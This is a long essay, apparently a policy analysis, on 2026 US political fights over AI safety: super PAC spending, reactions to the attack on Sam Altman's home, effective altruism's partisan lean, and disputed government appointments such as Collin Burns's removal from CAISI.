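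The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026 and promised another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred the network from spending these donations on elections. That restriction may matter less than it seems, because the $40 million can fund the network's other work and free more of its remaining money for campaigns. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the Public First super PAC, and he and five Anthropic employees together gave more than $2.2 million, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026).

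The two camps and other AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count by the writer Molly White that Stan cites. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) puts the AI and cryptocurrency industries' combined spending at $250 million. Cryptocurrency spent $170 million of that, more than twice as much as AI. The Campaign Legal Center's figure for AI is higher, at more than $180 million, because it counts what companies and executives gave to political groups, including money the groups had not spent on races.

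The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act. Public First spent nearly twice as much, about $15 million, to support him, even though this is the race that best fits the account of an industry punishing a regulator. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

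Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in the South Carolina Senate race. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. That may be because voters dislike it. In a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who took money from an AI super PAC, according to Landymore. But the survey came from Guardrails Action, which campaigns against that spending, and people often exaggerate how much one donation would change their vote.

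A side whose money repels voters has an obvious reason to talk about its opponents' donors. The committees also fit their language to the audience. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found AI super PACs praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Such groups could easily choose the word "doomer" to suit an audience too. But Public First has a separate arm for each party, so both sides tailor their messages.

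### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an exterior gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Federal officials allege that he was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document about humanity's "impending extinction" and his plan to kill Altman, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, ABC7 San Francisco reported in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

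Krishnan, then a White House adviser, wrote two days after the attack that "the doomers" should look hard at "what they have helped incite". Wright quotes another post in which Krishnan called the attack the "logical outcome" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Weiss-Blatt read messages by the accused and saw a long process of radicalisation shaped by talk of existential risk.

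Lehane told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". News reports presented this as blaming the "doomers". *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him at greater length. Lehane described two extremes: the "doomers", with their "very, very negative and dark view of humanity", and the optimists, whom he mocked for promising everyone a beachside home. He also said that AI companies must explain the technology's benefits better.

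The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* argued that people who believe AI threatens everyone, and that the greatest good justifies extreme means, have no reason to stop at petitions once petitions fail. The article accepts that safety groups were sincere in condemning the attack, but says they have never explained what their followers should do if democracy is too slow.

Even a utilitarian has a good answer to this. Burning one executive's house would not stop several companies and governments from building AI, and it would discredit everyone trying to stop them by law. Most people who fear a catastrophe also think murder is wrong whatever it might achieve. Transformer adds that decades of warnings about climate change did not produce the attacks on oil executives that this reasoning would predict. The Dossier also attributed a second incident at Altman's home that weekend to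 "followers", although the two people arrested had no reported connection to Moreno-Gama or his cause.

Still, PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) confirmed that Moreno-Gama had joined its public Discord chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. PauseAI said he had no role in the organisation and had attended none of its events. It condemned the attack and called attempts to discredit the wider movement "opportunistic".

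Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, said the AI safety community was not to blame. But he said some people could see arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, so the community had to work constantly against radicalisation. The Center for AI Safety had already parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to "burn" the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the language.

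Others turned the accusation back on the industry. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* pointed out that AI executives had spread warnings of disaster themselves, partly as a sales tactic, and were now telling everyone to calm down. Wright thought nobody was morally responsible for a crime they hadn't encouraged. But if people wanted to speculate about causes, he saw no reason to blame Yudkowsky's arguments more than the impression that men like Brockman were using their money to keep such arguments out of politics. Anger about AI also doesn't depend on a theory of extinction. Days before the firebombing, somebody shot at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data centre, leaving a note that read "No data centers".

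### Paid influencers on both sides

Safety groups also pay people to spread their message. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British group, sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. All the videos on ControlAI's own channel received about 8,000 views in total over 2025 and 2026. The Frame Fellowship supported creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their output in that time to deal with AI's effects on society.

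The Future of Life Institute's programme costs $1.2 million a year, far less than the $1 billion in Sacks's claim. Some of the creators also keep their own opinions. Hank Green, who runs SciShow, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. The industry's side probably pays influencers too, judging by the posts that Model Republic examined. Even so, an advocate who calls the "doomer" label a paid campaign has to accept questions about the movement's own payments. Crozier (2026) raised some of these questions in the Washington Examiner in September, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, which tied organisations that warn about AI to Anthropic's allies.

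### Critics who want more regulation

An investor who would lose money under a new law may still be right that the law is bad. Adelstein told Roytburg that the wealth of some people who worry about AI "isn't an argument against" the risk, and the same reasoning applies to Sacks. His financial interest is a reason to check his claims about the donors, but he was roughly correct about how much they gave.

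Self-interest also can't explain the critics who have nothing to gain from deregulation. Gyauch-Lewis, writing in the left-wing New Republic, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. A former Biden official told Politico that on the left in Washington "they think EAs are the devil". *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) compares AI safety researchers to people paid to worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into humans. Greenwood wants experienced engineers and officials to regulate AI as they regulated drones, through a long and boring process.

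These critics show that people can sincerely dislike effective altruism, but Republicans may have come to dislike it for different reasons. Gyauch-Lewis thinks the movement serves technology billionaires, while Sacks thinks it obstructs them. Even sincere critics can time their accusations for when they are most useful.

### Telling dislike from tactics

Researchers could count how often members of Congress, officials and industry figures use "doomer" and "effective altruist" each week, and compare the counts with the dates of votes, hearings and vetoes. Tactical use should rise before a decision and fall after it. Use driven by sincere dislike should be steadier, or should follow events that reflect badly on effective altruism, such as the collapse of FTX.

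They could also check whether critics are consistent. Critics who object to effective altruists' influence should still object when the movement supports a policy they like, such as export controls on chips. Critics who only want to stop regulation should attack the same bill just as hard when a church or a trade union proposes it. In September, Trump's allies concentrated on Amodei although the heads of rival companies had endorsed his call for a slowdown. That looks like hostility to effective altruism in particular, but Amodei had also written the call and was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

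Donations would be harder to interpret. If a member starts saying "doomer" after receiving money from Leading the Future, the donors may have chosen that member because they already knew the member's views, just as Open Philanthropy chose grantees who shared its concerns. Internal messages and the super PACs' own tests of slogans would be better evidence, especially if they showed people privately dismissing a charge they made in public. Republicans who take no money from the technology industry and want strict AI laws would be the clearest cases. If they distrust effective altruists as much as Sacks does, their reason can't be a wish to defeat regulation.

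## The argument that AI safety advocates tied themselves to the Democrats

Some people in AI safety think the field brought much of this hostility on itself. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researcher, argued in 2026 that AI safety would be in a much better position if it had been more committed to seeking the truth a decade earlier. He thought the people working on AI governance would then have been less likely to side with the Democrats and alienate Trump's supporters. Ngo had a personal reason to resent the field's politics, since a research organisation had just withdrawn a job offer to him because it worried that his political posts would put off other recruits.

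One reader replied that the field was in fairly good shape because members of both parties supported bills such as the FRONTIER Act, from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. The reader also expected AI safety to become partisan by 2028 whatever effective altruists had done, since American politics divides people over almost any issue that gets enough attention.

### Political leanings

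Effective altruists lean heavily left. In the movement's 2024 survey, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left and 4.5% on the right or centre-right, while 11.9% chose the centre and 7.3% called themselves libertarians.

The 2,078 respondents volunteered, and no one knows how well they represent the movement because there is no list of all effective altruists. The organisers suspect that less committed people are less likely to answer. But conservatives would have to be about fifteen times less likely to answer than people on the left for the movement to contain equal numbers of each. The survey also covers every country, but in the 2019 survey the lean to the left was slightly stronger among respondents living in the United States, where 77% were on the left or centre-left and about 3% on the right or centre-right.

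Education explains only part of this, since about 36% of Americans with postgraduate degrees call themselves liberal and 27% conservative. Conservatives may also be more likely to leave, though the evidence is weak. Of the 79 right-of-centre respondents whom the organisers tried to trace from 2022 to 2024, 85% did not reappear, compared with 75% of those on the left. The difference could be due to chance because there were so few conservatives, and some respondents may have used another email address.

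These surveys cover effective altruists, many of whom are not involved with AI. The best evidence on AI policy itself comes from Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy recommended grants in the field. He acknowledged in writing in late 2024 that most people working on AI policy were left of centre and knew more people in left-of-centre policy circles. He considered work with conservative audiences especially urgent and neglected.

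### Donations

Sam Bankman-Fried was the movement's best-known political donor. In *Bankman-Fried made Agriculture panel members focus of campaign support* (2022), Roll Call counted at least $39.8 million in disclosed contributions from him, $23.5 million from his colleague Ryan Salame and $8 million from another FTX executive, Nishad Singh. According to Roll Call's *FTX leaders' political donations topped $1M weeks before bankruptcy* (2023), at least $44.6 million of the money linked to FTX in that election cycle went to liberal candidates and causes, and at least $23.9 million went to Republicans.

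Before his arrest, Bankman-Fried told an interviewer that he had given about the same amount to each party and that "all my Republican donations were dark", meaning concealed, Blockworks reported. Prosecutors' allegations partly support him. They alleged that he used two colleagues as straw donors, who gave his money under their own names, according to Fortune (2023). One of them gave to Republicans and "publicly aligned himself with conservatives". An internal spreadsheet listed more than $100 million in political contributions, about $30 million more than Roll Call's total. The difference could include hidden gifts to Republicans, but the spreadsheet's total doesn't show who received the money.

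Secret donations were unlikely to give effective altruism a bipartisan reputation, and the movement's most visible campaign was for a Democrat. In 2022, a committee funded by Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who ran in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Oregon and lost.

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have given overwhelmingly to Democrats, according to OpenSecrets data reported by the Daily Caller News Foundation. Their politics may also have limited what AI safety groups could do. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund American policy work that was even slightly right of centre, because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party and didn't want to be associated with such work. A group that started working with conservatives might therefore lose all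 its funding.

One defender of Open Philanthropy called this false. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but said the limits were much narrower than Habryka claimed. He said other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, and that his team had spent years looking for good proposals and found only a few. Open Philanthropy had not avoided conservatives on every subject, since it had supported a criminal justice programme at the American Conservative Union, which runs the CPAC conference.

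Habryka had lost funding from Good Ventures. When he repeated his account in a May 2025 podcast, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, the hosts warned listeners that it was one-sided, and Open Philanthropy sent a written response. Even without Habryka's account, Muehlhauser's admission shows that the largest donor was reluctant to fund some conservative work. Muehlhauser's point about the lack of proposals is a weak defence, because people who expect the main funder to refuse them have little reason to found an organisation. In October 2025 Good Ventures said it would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants, case by case.

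### The executive order

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was the advocates' biggest federal success. Biden issued it without a vote in Congress, so Trump was able to revoke it without one on his first day back in office.

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, thinks it was careless to push for an order that only one party supported. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025) and the discussion below it, he said he had advised advocates to "insist that the bills you endorse have co-sponsors from both parties". He also thought the order achieved little, since a company could report that its model was dangerous and then release it anyway. Congress would have had to pass further laws, and he argued that going around legislators made that harder.

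Another participant agreed that working with Biden had created lasting Republican opposition but defended the choice, because many advocates thought Congress would do nothing significant soon and that time was running out. They argued that the order drew attention to safety testing and made it easier to talk about regulating how companies train models, and that having to report bad results gives a company a reason to avoid them. They conceded that Green-Lowe might be right about the order overall.

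Green-Lowe had a stake in the argument because he led an advocacy group and was urging donors to move money from research to advocacy. His own strategy was also slow. The Center for AI Policy drafted legislation and encouraged Congress to pass it, but he did not expect quick success and was mainly preparing for a crisis that would change legislators' minds. If dangerous AI had arrived before that crisis, a modest order in 2023 might have done more good than a better bill that Congress had not yet passed.

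The advocates also had little control over what else went into the order. It covered discrimination and workers' rights as well as the safety of the largest models, and many Republican attacks were about those other subjects. Trump said he would cancel it and stop the use of AI to censor Americans, while Ted Cruz complained of "woke" standards. The safety provisions were cancelled along with the rest. Third Way (2026), a centre-left think tank, complained that presidents had made and scrapped the rules for advanced models several times since 2023 "simply by the stroke of a pen".

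### Biden officials at Anthropic

The connection to Biden outlasted his presidency because some of his AI officials went to Anthropic. They included Elizabeth Kelly, who had directed the AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at the National Security Council. Ben Buchanan became an outside adviser. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that officials complained about these hires at a White House meeting in the spring of 2025. The officials were already angry that Anthropic was lobbying against the proposed ban on state AI laws and that Buchanan opposed a deal to send advanced chips to the Gulf states.

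David Sacks brought the complaint to a much larger audience on 1 March 2026, two days after the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, when he wrote on X, "Guess where those Biden AI staffers went to work". MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site, said the post had drawn nearly 60 million views.

Dario Amodei had answered this kind of criticism the previous October, writing that every major AI company hired policy experts from both parties and that Anthropic's advisory council included senior former Trump officials. Albergotti also names two members of Anthropic's policy staff who had worked for Republicans. Former officials often join the industry they dealt with in government, and Anthropic hired the former Biden officials too late to explain why Republicans opposed Biden's order in 2023 and 2024. But those hires gave the new administration a reason to see Anthropic as a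 company that hired its opponents, particularly as Buchanan was still arguing against the administration's policies.

### Warnings from inside the movement

In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, a pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum urged young American effective altruists to become Republicans. *Go Republican, Young EA!* argued that Republicans would probably win Congress that year and had an even chance of winning the presidency in 2024. Young conservatives were scarce, so an ambitious one could rise quickly. Neither party had a settled view on AI, and the post noted that nobody knew what Republicans would think about it in two years. Its author suspected that effective altruists avoided the party mostly because joining would embarrass them in front of their friends.

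Readers objected that someone with left-wing beliefs would have to hide them or risk being treated as "a hostile invader". A Republican official, they added, would also have to help elect other Republicans and carry out policies on climate or immigration that many effective altruists thought harmful. Several readers preferred to make existing conservatives feel welcome. The author then narrowed the advice from people interested in public policy to people interested in partisan politics. One reader who worked with Republicans on immigration offered some support, saying that they responded well to talk of cutting red tape but that few advocates approached them that way.

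Jeffrey Heninger gave a more detailed warning in 2024, when he studied how environmentalism became partisan to learn how AI safety could avoid the same fate. AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, the first post in his series, points out that the partisan divide over environmentalism is wider than on other American issues, in other countries or in the United States in the 1980s. The Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but between 1989 and 2001 it refused to ratify four others that the United States had signed. In *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, Heninger attributes the change mainly to individual decisions, as climate scientists and environmentalists sought Democratic allies in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still willing to listen.

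*A Review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan* asks whether a wider Republican distrust of science and universities explains more than Heninger allows. It also suggests that some environmentalists' choices may have been reasonable gambles that failed. Heninger thought fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks deserved more blame than environmentalists, but he studied environmentalists because activists can change only their own behaviour. His conclusions are therefore more useful as advice than as an explanation of who caused the split.

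Other insiders blame what advocates say in public. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* imagines an astronomer who discovers an asteroid that may hit the Earth. If she also spent her spare time posting about zoning, people would start to doubt the asteroid. The essay asks AI safety advocates to stop commenting on unrelated politics and to find supporters in both parties. One reader thought the field had made the opposite mistake, because its aversion to the left had led safety-minded people to join AI companies, while an alliance with the left would have made them warier of the profit motive. The author answered that much of the left thought AI was a scam, which made it a poor ally for people who feared AI would be too powerful.

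### Whether Republicans would have objected anyway

Green-Lowe attributed Republican opposition to both a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject everything Biden had done. If the second mattered most, Republicans should have been more willing to accept similar ideas from a president of their own party.

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on the security of advanced AI is a partial test of whether acceptance of AI oversight depends on who proposes it. The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". But NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the same section contained the beginnings of a system that could support mandatory oversight, and notes that some commentators thought Trump had borrowed from Biden. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed the White House that spring, however,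 so Trump may have accepted more oversight because the danger looked more real rather than because the proposal was his own.

Some free-market conservatives objected even to Trump's executive order on AI. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, one analyst warned against turning voluntary cooperation into "an unofficial system of AI governance". Dislike of Biden can't explain that objection, which suggests that a more bipartisan AI safety movement would still have met strong resistance to licensing.

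Chip export controls are a better test of how much damage association with Biden did. His administration introduced them with help from Jason Matheny and Buchanan, yet many congressional Republicans wanted stricter enforcement. The association with Biden, the connection to Open Philanthropy and a general dislike of regulation were not enough to make these Republicans reject a policy they wanted for their own reasons.

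Timing is another reason not to blame the executive order for everything. Marc Andreessen published his attack on "doomers" in June 2023, more than four months before Biden signed the order. Investors who opposed any new rules would have looked for Republican allies whatever the advocates did. The order probably made those allies easier to find, since Republicans could then oppose AI safety rules as part of Biden's record.

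### What advocates could have done

Republicans controlled the House from January 2023, so any new AI law needed their votes. Advocates of legislation therefore needed sponsors in both parties, as Green-Lowe advised. Some Republicans were willing to work on AI legislation. Todd Young and Mike Rounds were helping Chuck Schumer with it, and in September 2023 Josh Hawley joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in proposing licences for the most powerful models. Advocates could have asked such senators to endorse the safety provisions of Biden's order before he signed it.

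Advocates could have pressed for a separate, narrower executive order on the most powerful models, without the provisions on discrimination and employment. Biden might have said no, and Trump might have revoked that order too, but Republicans would have found it harder to dismiss safety testing as a way of imposing left-wing views. Refusing to help the administration would have made less sense, because Biden's officials were writing the rules and experts who want to influence policy have to work with whoever is in office.

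The movement had more control over its own money and staff. Good Ventures could have made its 2025 statement about conservative grants in 2021, and advocacy groups could have hired people who already had friends in Republican offices. These steps would have taken years to produce results, so the 2022 post's advice was most useful early on, when hardly anyone followed it.

Some effective altruists drew the opposite lesson from Trump's victory and thought the movement should have done more to help the Democrats win in 2024. They considered it a failure in itself that his administration was in power as transformative AI approached. Someone replied to one of them that the election had not been close enough for effective altruists to change the result. If so, a larger campaign for Kamala Harris would have left them with the same president and an even stronger reputation as Democrats.

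## Whether the affiliation cost people jobs, grants or access

An official who calls effective altruism dystopian may still hire, fund or consult people connected with it. Only a few decisions since 2023 are public in enough detail to assess whether the connection mattered. Most of these are hard to interpret because the person had also worked for Anthropic or the Biden administration, either of which alone could have put off a Republican White House.

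### Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run CAISI, the body that tests AI models for the government, but he lost the post within days. Burns was a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic.

According to a summary in the technology newsletter Ben's Bites, Ian Duncan of the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had pushed Burns out after four days on the job. The Commerce Department gave its version to the Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, which reported on 23 April that Burns was still in the "onboarding process" when the department selected Chris Fall instead (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, but gave no reason.

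The two accounts could both be accurate, since new federal employees often spend their first days on paperwork and Burns could have been on the job while still onboarding. The Daily Signal's article originally said that Burns would leave CAISI, and the outlet later changed it. In November the Associated Press wrote that the director had been "hired and then fired within days" (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Burns therefore seems likely to have started work. The claim that the White House made the decision rests mainly on the Post's unnamed sources.

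The reports that give a reason point to Anthropic. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*, published in July, says the administration removed Burns "over his ties to Anthropic", but doesn't give a source for this. Mitchell wrote that Burns's hiring would have been significant because Anthropic was at odds with the administration. Neither article mentions effective altruism, nor does the Commerce Department's statement.

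The administration could have objected to Burns for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk weeks earlier. CAISI's director also oversees tests of models from Anthropic and its competitors, so a recent Anthropic employee would have faced questions about favouritism under any administration. Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, had more experience managing a government body.

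Effective altruism may still have counted against Burns indirectly. Pete Hegseth had already accused Anthropic of using the movement's rhetoric, so an official who disliked effective altruism might have taken a job at Anthropic as a sign of belonging to it. But Scribner reported that top administration figures began regularly attacking effective altruism only in September, and nobody is known to have raised it against Burns in April.

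There is fairly good evidence that Burns lost a federal job because he had worked at Anthropic, but only weak evidence that he lost it because of effective altruism. It would be easier to tell the two reasons apart if the White House had also rejected an effective altruist who had never worked at Anthropic, or an Anthropic engineer with no interest in effective altruism, but no such cases are public. The Commerce Department knew where Burns had worked when it chose him, so at least some officials in the administration had found his background acceptable.

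### Chris Fall and the vacant post

Fall led CAISI for about three months. When the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, an official said his appointment had always been temporary and that Arvind Raman, the new head of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Yet in April the department had announced Fall as CAISI's "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, and its statement to the Daily Signal did not call the appointment temporary. Collins (2026) wrote in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason for his departure.

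On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its test results (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Fall resigned less than four weeks later. That may be a coincidence, since neither he nor the department has publicly connected the two.

No report links Fall to effective altruism or Anthropic, and he had already served under Trump. His departure suggests the job was hard to keep regardless of affiliation. It had also been hard to fill before Burns. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, announced her departure in early February 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that neither the institute nor NIST then had a permanent head.

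The Commerce Department expected to name Fall's successor within weeks. Raman was still acting director in November, the Associated Press reported, and the administration had renamed the body again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

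Burns was removed after four days, whereas Fall resigned after three months. High turnover in organisations like that makes Burns's short stay only a little less remarkable.

### Paul Christiano

In March 2024, during the Biden administration, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees and scientists were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the AI Safety Institute. At least two unnamed sources said staff feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. They also complained that senior officials had rushed the appointment through without the usual process.

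Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, still made Christiano head of AI safety the following month, and no wave of resignations seems to have followed. Of the known cases, this is the one in which people most clearly cited the movement as their objection.

The complaint about procedure makes it hard to know how much the affiliation mattered to the staff. Civil servants often resent a political appointee's choice of an outsider, and the staff might have objected to anyone hired that way. Some probably had scientific doubts as well. Three months earlier, House members of both parties had told NIST that AI safety research was too self-referential. But Christiano was well qualified to test advanced models. He had founded a research group that tested them for OpenAI and Anthropic before the government had an institute to do so.

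Christiano had also been a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board, and he stepped down to join the government. Burns had likewise left Anthropic before he joined CAISI. Giving up formal ties to the company was enough under Biden but apparently not under Trump, which fits the explanation that Burns lost the job because of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. The comparison is imperfect because Christiano's post was below director and his opponents were government scientists, not Republican politicians.

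### The RAND award

The only known dispute over a federal grant also dates from the Biden years. In December 2023, the House Science Committee's leaders wrote to NIST about how the AI Safety Institute would fund outside research. Politico reported that RAND was expected to receive the funding. NIST replied that it had made no decision and was considering a competitive process.

NIST does not appear to have announced an award to RAND afterwards. Critics may have stopped one, but NIST may also never have chosen RAND, and the new institute had very little money to give. Even if the letter did stop a grant, the objections in its published passages were about openness and research quality, not RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy. The case is therefore poor evidence of a penalty for affiliation, and no evidence that Republicans alone imposed one.

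### Horizon fellows in Republican offices

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is probably a better test than any one person's career, because it offers fellows to both parties every year and critics have publicised its Open Philanthropy funding since 2023. If that connection had become a serious liability, Republican offices would probably have stopped taking its fellows.

Horizon was still growing in 2026. Its advertisement for the 2026 class, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, which appeared on effective altruism's opportunities board, mentioned a community of more than 85 fellows and alumni. A year later, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) put it at more than 100. According to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Horizon reported in its review of 2025 that all its programmes together had helped over 150 people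 into technology policy in three years.

None of these numbers can show whether Republicans lost interest in Horizon fellows. A total that includes alumni goes up every year even if one party stops taking fellows. The Washington Examiner counted fellows by party, but there is no similar count from an earlier or later year. Nobody seems to have published the number of Republican offices that considered a Horizon fellow and declined.

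A little more evidence comes from the executive branch. In an undated notice on a Rutgers careers page, Horizon lists past placements at the White House, the Department of Commerce and the "Department of War". Trump gave the Defense Department that additional name in September 2025, so the notice must be later, but the placements could be older, since Horizon may have updated the name. In July 2026, Horizon was still offering applicants places in federal agencies, which it would have had little reason to do if every agency under Trump refused its fellows. It may still have been finding fewer hosts than before.

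Some Republicans want more help with AI. In October 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, whom Trump endorsed, was looking for a fellow to work only on AI. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, found no other House member who had recruited personal staff solely for AI. Moran is not on the committees that handle the main AI bills, so he can't rely on their experts. Irwin also reports that most Republican politicians are reluctant to discuss the risks of an industry so close to the president.

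Moran's job opening doesn't show whether he would accept someone with ties to effective altruism. But many of the people who know both AI and Washington have been through a programme that Open Philanthropy funded, and an office that excluded them all would have far fewer candidates. A Republican who hired one of them directly would also avoid the complaint that donors pay congressional staff.

### Dario Amodei and the White House

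Some months before September 2026, members of Anthropic's team asked whether Dario Amodei could meet Trump. White House officials discouraged the idea, and an unnamed senior official told Curi and Caputo that the president would find Amodei "a little too weird". The official could have meant Amodei's manner, his beliefs about AI or his connection to effective altruism. Curi and Caputo add that the White House and its allies thought Anthropic employed too many "Biden-era liberals, Democrats and strange Californians", a complaint about party and culture.

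The same reporters repeated the story three days later but wrote only that "some" had advised against a meeting. It is therefore unclear how many people shared this view, or whether Trump knew of the request.

In February Trump had written of Anthropic that the government "will not do business with them again!" But on 17 April his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, received Amodei at the White House, according to US media reports cited in The News' *White House hosts 'productive' visit with Anthropic CEO* (2026). They wanted to discuss Mythos, a new model that Anthropic had given to only a few dozen organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive". When reporters asked Trump about it, he said, "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic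 Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026).

Bessent was worried about what Mythos could do to banks, and Wiles listened to him and helped reopen contact with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Even David Sacks took the model seriously, saying that people always had to ask whether Anthropic's warnings were part of its "Chicken Little routine", but that this warning was "more on the real side" (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was already using Mythos despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

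Amodei's visit came less than a week before the Daily Signal reported that Fall would replace Burns. The government needed Anthropic's cooperation to use Mythos and prepare for its dangers, but it could find someone else to run CAISI. Even officials who disliked everything about Anthropic would have had reason to treat Amodei and Burns differently.

Anthropic faced further trouble despite its contact with the White House. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company's newest models in June over their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and lifted them after about two weeks. Days after the controls began, Amodei joined Trump, several cabinet members and the heads of other AI companies at a working lunch during the G7 summit in France, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026).

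Trump and Amodei finally met privately on Sunday 27 September. Trump's allies had circulated the memo presenting Amodei as a founder of effective altruism that week, and on the Friday a federal appeals court had rejected Anthropic's challenge to the supply chain designation. Trump told reporters that day that he was having dinner with Amodei at 10 p.m. (ABC News, *Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate*, 2026). *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Washington Post's confirmation that it was their first one-on-one meeting.

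Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Trump personally invited Amodei after a scheduling conflict kept Amodei from a state dinner. They describe time with this president as "priceless for any company", because his moods and personal relationships shape so much of his administration's work. If so, the earlier advice may have done real harm to Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon while its chief executive had no private meeting with Trump. But by late September Trump had heard all his officials' public accusations about effective altruism, and he still asked Amodei to dinner.

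### People who were never considered

Almost everything known about these cases comes from journalists, who report on appointments that go wrong but rarely learn when an official crosses a candidate off a list. The number of public dismissals can therefore be very misleading about how many people an affiliation has kept out.

Suppose an agency has 20 AI jobs and 100 equally qualified applicants, 30 of whom have ties to effective altruism. If its officials reject all 30 before the interviews, there is no firing for newspapers to report. A second agency with the same openings and applicants ignores the ties and hires six of the 30, the number expected by chance. The White House then removes one of the six. Newspapers report a purge at the second agency, although it still employs five people with ties to the movement and the first employs none.

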